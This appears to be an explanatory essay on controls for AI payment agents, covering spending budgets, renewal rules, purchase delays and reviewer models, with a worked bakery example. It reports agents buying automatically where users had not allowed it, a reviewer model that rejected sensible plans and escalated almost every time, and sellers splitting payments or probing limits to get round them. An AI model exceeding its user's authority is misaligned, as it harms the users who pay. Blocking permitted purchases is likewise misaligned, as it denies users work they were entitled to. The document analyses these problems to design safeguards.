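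PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported on 2 October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has released a draft framework for sharing this information and asked for comments.

PYMNTS also noted in its report on November's banking conference that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so a user's chance of a refund may depend on which card the agent used. An agent sent to buy one item could also gain access to more of a bank account than it needs. A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That liability would give providers a strong reason to improve their controls,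 but it wouldn't help a user whose agent followed instructions that were too loose.

### A $600 limit and a $769 bill

Suppose a bakery owner tells an agent to spend up to $600 on accounting software. The owner signs an open payment mandate that allows at most $600 per payment and permits repeated use. Without that permission, the agent could use the mandate for only one order. The agent accepts the seller's $49 set-up fee, then a $540 annual plan that renews automatically at $900, and finally a $180 payroll module.

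Each payment is below the $600 limit, but the total is $769. The limit would have blocked a single order for all three items, so the seller got around it by splitting the sale. Each payment would still be recorded as complying with the agent's mandate.

The table shows how four other controls would treat each step, and which legal idea each one resembles:

| Control | Legal idea | Set-up fee, $49 | Annual plan, $540 | Payroll module, $180 |
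|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 limit per payment | Authority | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| $600 limit on the total | Authority | Allows it | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Renewal rule | Implied terms | Allows it | Asks the owner | Allows it |
| Delay before acceptance | Cooling-off periods | Owner can stop it | Owner can stop it | Owner can stop it |
| Review by a fresh model | Unconscionability | Probably allows it | Should question the renewal | Should question the total |

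AP2's *Payment Mandate* uses "budget" to mean a limit on total spending. A payment goes through only if it would keep total spending under the mandate within the budget. After paying for the plan, the bakery has spent $589 and has $11 left, so the payment for the payroll module fails.

Small technical choices can make a budget ineffective. A budget applies to only one mandate, so three mandates with $600 budgets would allow $1,800 in spending. With the payments company Dakota's own mandates, replacing one to change its limit used to give the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now counts past spending against the new limit, so if an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the user raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

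AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum payment in cents, but one example appears to use dollars, and the documentation gives no unit for the budget. If one program records the bakery's $600 limit as 60,000, meaning cents, and another reads that number as dollars, the limit becomes $60,000.

None of AP2's listed limits covers a contract's renewal price. The $600 payment limit might block the $900 renewal if the seller needed the mandate again, but by then the mandate has probably expired and the seller can charge the card on file. Even if the payment fails, the bakery may still owe $900 under the contract, so the agent has to check the renewal terms before it accepts the plan. Under the default suggested earlier, it would ask the owner about any renewal that lasts more than a month or costs more than the original price.

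Developers can add a renewal limit to AP2 themselves. A shop or wallet must treat any limit it doesn't recognise as not met, so it couldn't ignore a new renewal limit, though it might block some legitimate purchases at first.

A delay has to come before the agent accepts. If the agent accepts the plan at once and pays a day later, the bakery is probably already bound by a contract, which a business usually has no statutory right to cancel. The agent could instead tell the owner what it is about to buy and wait a day before each acceptance. If all three offers arrived in one afternoon, the owner would then see the full $769 and the $900 renewal in time to stop the purchases. Offers that arrived a week apart would look like three modest purchases, so each notice should include the running total and any renewal price.

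Like the fresh model suggested earlier for deciding on returns, the reviewer would see the owner's instruction, the terms and past purchases, but not the negotiation. Review is most useful when the total is within the spending limit. If the payroll module cost $9, the total would be $598, and only a reviewer would check whether the bakery wanted payroll software.

### Evidence for the four controls

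*Preference Is Not Permission*, an October 2026 study, is relevant to all of these controls. The researchers built shopping cases from real purchase histories and reviews of clothes and hotels. At first, everything in each case favoured buying: the item suited the shopper, the information settled the shopper's main concern, the price was normal and the shopper could return the item. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, or two in a few cases, and asked 16 models what to do. They also asked 15 people to imagine being the shopper and say whether the agent should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. These people gave 1,110 answers in total on 270 cases.

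A user can limit total spending because an agent's actual authority ends where the user's instructions do. The models almost never broke a stated limit, but below it, price had little effect on whether they bought. With neutral or permissive instructions, they went ahead with the purchase in 91 to 99 percent of cases, whether the price was 12 or 90 percent of the limit. A $600 limit would therefore stop a $700 plan without encouraging the agent to look for one at $300. The study covered single purchases, so it doesn't show whether a model can keep track of a running total, but ordinary software can do this reliably.

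Like an implied term in a contract, the renewal rule adds a limit that the user would probably have wanted. The closest evidence is an imperfect comparison, because it concerns purchases the shopper couldn't undo, whereas the bakery could still cancel before the renewal. Models held back from 92 percent of final-sale clothes and 81 percent of non-refundable hotel rooms under the most cautious instructions, but from only 17 and 10 percent under the most permissive. An owner who tells an agent not to bother them can't count on it to be careful about long commitments, which is a good reason to enforce the rule outside the model.

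The evidence for delaying an agent's purchases is weaker, and no experiment has tested such a delay. People seem to want to review a purchase first. Even when everything favoured the purchase, 37 of 63 answers withheld permission to buy automatically, and 33 of those asked for confirmation. But participants in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't seem to notice when they got worse deals, so time to review may not be enough.

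Independent review resembles a court's review for unconscionability because an outsider judges the bargain. A court also considers how the parties reached the bargain. A reviewer that never sees the negotiation can't do that, but the seller's pressure can't influence it either.

The October study tested a reviewer of this kind. Before each purchase, a cheaper second model read the product information and the shopper's main concern. If the information didn't settle the concern, the agent had to ask the user. For all 16 models, the reviewer blocked every purchase that lacked adequate evidence, including purchases where the agent had detected no problem. With the most permissive instructions, the reviewer generated 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had asked about everything.

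These results probably overstate how well the reviewer would work in practice. The researchers created the gaps in the evidence themselves, and those gaps may be easier to spot than ones on a real website. They also applied the reviewer's verdicts to decisions they had already recorded. The reviewer checked product information rather than a series of charges, so it is unknown whether it would catch the payroll module.

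Other experiments give mixed support for independent review. In the dead-end searches, a misleading history hindered most models, and relabelling it as someone else's made no clear difference, which is a reason to hide the negotiation from the reviewer. But o4-mini rejected sensible plans as well as bad ones when it acted as an adviser, and two copies of it escalated almost every time when they deliberated as peers. A reviewer should therefore be able to block a purchase without the agent's agreement, and developers should measure how many good purchases the reviewer blocks.

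### Limits that fit one person

The 15 people in *Preference Is Not Permission* often disagreed about when an agent should ask, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were willing to let the agent buy hotel rooms automatically in 50 percent of answers, compared with 25 percent for clothes.

Some of this disagreement was predictable. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own answers correctly predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in a median of 79 percent of new cases, with a range of 61 to 93 percent. Personal boundaries learned this way also did better overall than 80 combinations of language model and standing instruction, even when the researchers picked the best combination for each person.

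The predictions didn't carry over to other kinds of purchase. For the one person who judged every case, a model trained and tested on the same kind of purchase was right 83 to 91 percent of the time. A model trained on clothes and tested on hotels, or the reverse, was right only 31 to 32 percent of the time, about the same as guessing among the three answers.

When agents were given a short list of written rules based on each person's answers, all 16 models made fewer unauthorised purchases. The rate fell by 18 to 55 percentage points, but the worst model still bought automatically in 48 percent of the cases where the person hadn't allowed it. The share of purchases that agents missed but the person would have allowed also rose, from 15 to 36 percent.

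For a bakery, learned limits make more sense for flour than for accounting software. An owner who orders ingredients every week can give 30 answers through normal business. Few owners buy accounting software often enough to do that, so explicit limits are more practical for those purchases. The participants also spent no money and were imagining someone else's preferences, and nobody was trying to change the agent's decisions.

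### Approval fatigue

The bakery's owner could insist on approving everything, but each request takes time, and someone who receives dozens may start approving them without reading.

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested the effect of limiting how many questions agents can ask. Eight models handled 382 customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed many of their preferences only when asked. With no limit, agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per task. The researchers then limited them to one, two or three questions per task.

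They measured the burden on the user as well as the number of questions. Each question has a cost of

1 + *e* + *w*

where *e* is the effort of reading it and *w* is how avoidable it was, both between 0 and 1. A clear question that only the user can answer costs close to 1. A confusing question about something the agent could have looked up costs close to 3. Another model assigned the scores. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference found the one with the higher cost more tiring 75 percent of the time.

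| Questions allowed | Reduction in the user's burden | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also report that agents kept 86 to 94 percent of their total score, but that figure makes the result look better than it is, because agents could complete many tasks without asking anything. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16 percent, so a firm limit worked much better.

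A limit on questions doesn't ensure that the agent asks the right ones. The researchers therefore had the agent's own model review each proposed question against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced the burden by a further 13 percent with little loss in performance. Without the record, review made the results slightly worse for the same burden. The bakery's reviewer also needs the owner's earlier answers, or it may ask again about something the owner has already settled. It should still not see the seller's messages.

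The experiment exempted confirmations that company policy required, and a purchasing agent should have a similar exemption. Otherwise it might use up its questions on minor details, such as the colour of the invoices, and have none left when the total passes $600. The bakery's agent can find the figures itself, but it needs the owner to decide whether to accept them. It could replace three questions with one: "With payroll, this costs $769 in the first year, $169 over your limit, and the plan renews at $900. Should I buy it?"

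These simulated users were always ready to answer, so the experiment measured the burden of questions but could not test whether people stop reading them. It is still unknown how many requests an owner can handle before approval becomes automatic.

### Lost deals and sellers who learn the limits

All of these controls will sometimes block a purchase the user would have wanted. If the bakery needs payroll software and every competitor charges $800 for the same package, blocking the module at $769 is a mistake unless the owner can quickly raise the limit. Oh and colleagues' rigid price schedule also lost most deals. A limit that prompts the agent to ask the user will block fewer good purchases than one that ends the sale.

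A delay can also cost money if an offer expires. Suppose waiting a day creates a 10 percent chance of losing a $60 discount and a 5 percent chance of the owner spotting an unwanted $180 module. On average, waiting costs $6 and saves $9, so it is worthwhile. If the module were $20, waiting would save only $1. A developer could therefore reserve delays for large or long commitments. The agent shouldn't take the seller's word that an offer is about to expire, because a seller can invent a deadline to avoid the delay.

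Sellers may also learn the spending limits and raise their prices to match, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' negotiations when buyers revealed their budgets. AP2 gives some protection by sending the list of goods to the shop and the spending limits to the payment companies, but a shop that processes its own payments could see both.

A seller can also discover a limit by testing it. If an order for $700 fails and one for $590 succeeds, the limit is probably between those amounts. A seller with many customers could test thousands of agents and learn which limits are common, especially if a popular agent gives every small business the same default.

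A limit on total spending caps the loss even when a seller knows the limit, but a seller who knows a per-payment limit can get around it by adding more payments. A seller who knows the total limit can still raise the price to that amount. If comparable accounting software costs $400, a seller who has found the bakery's limit can charge $600 without exceeding it. The owner would do better to set the limit near the price of comparable products, say $450, and have the agent ask before spending more.
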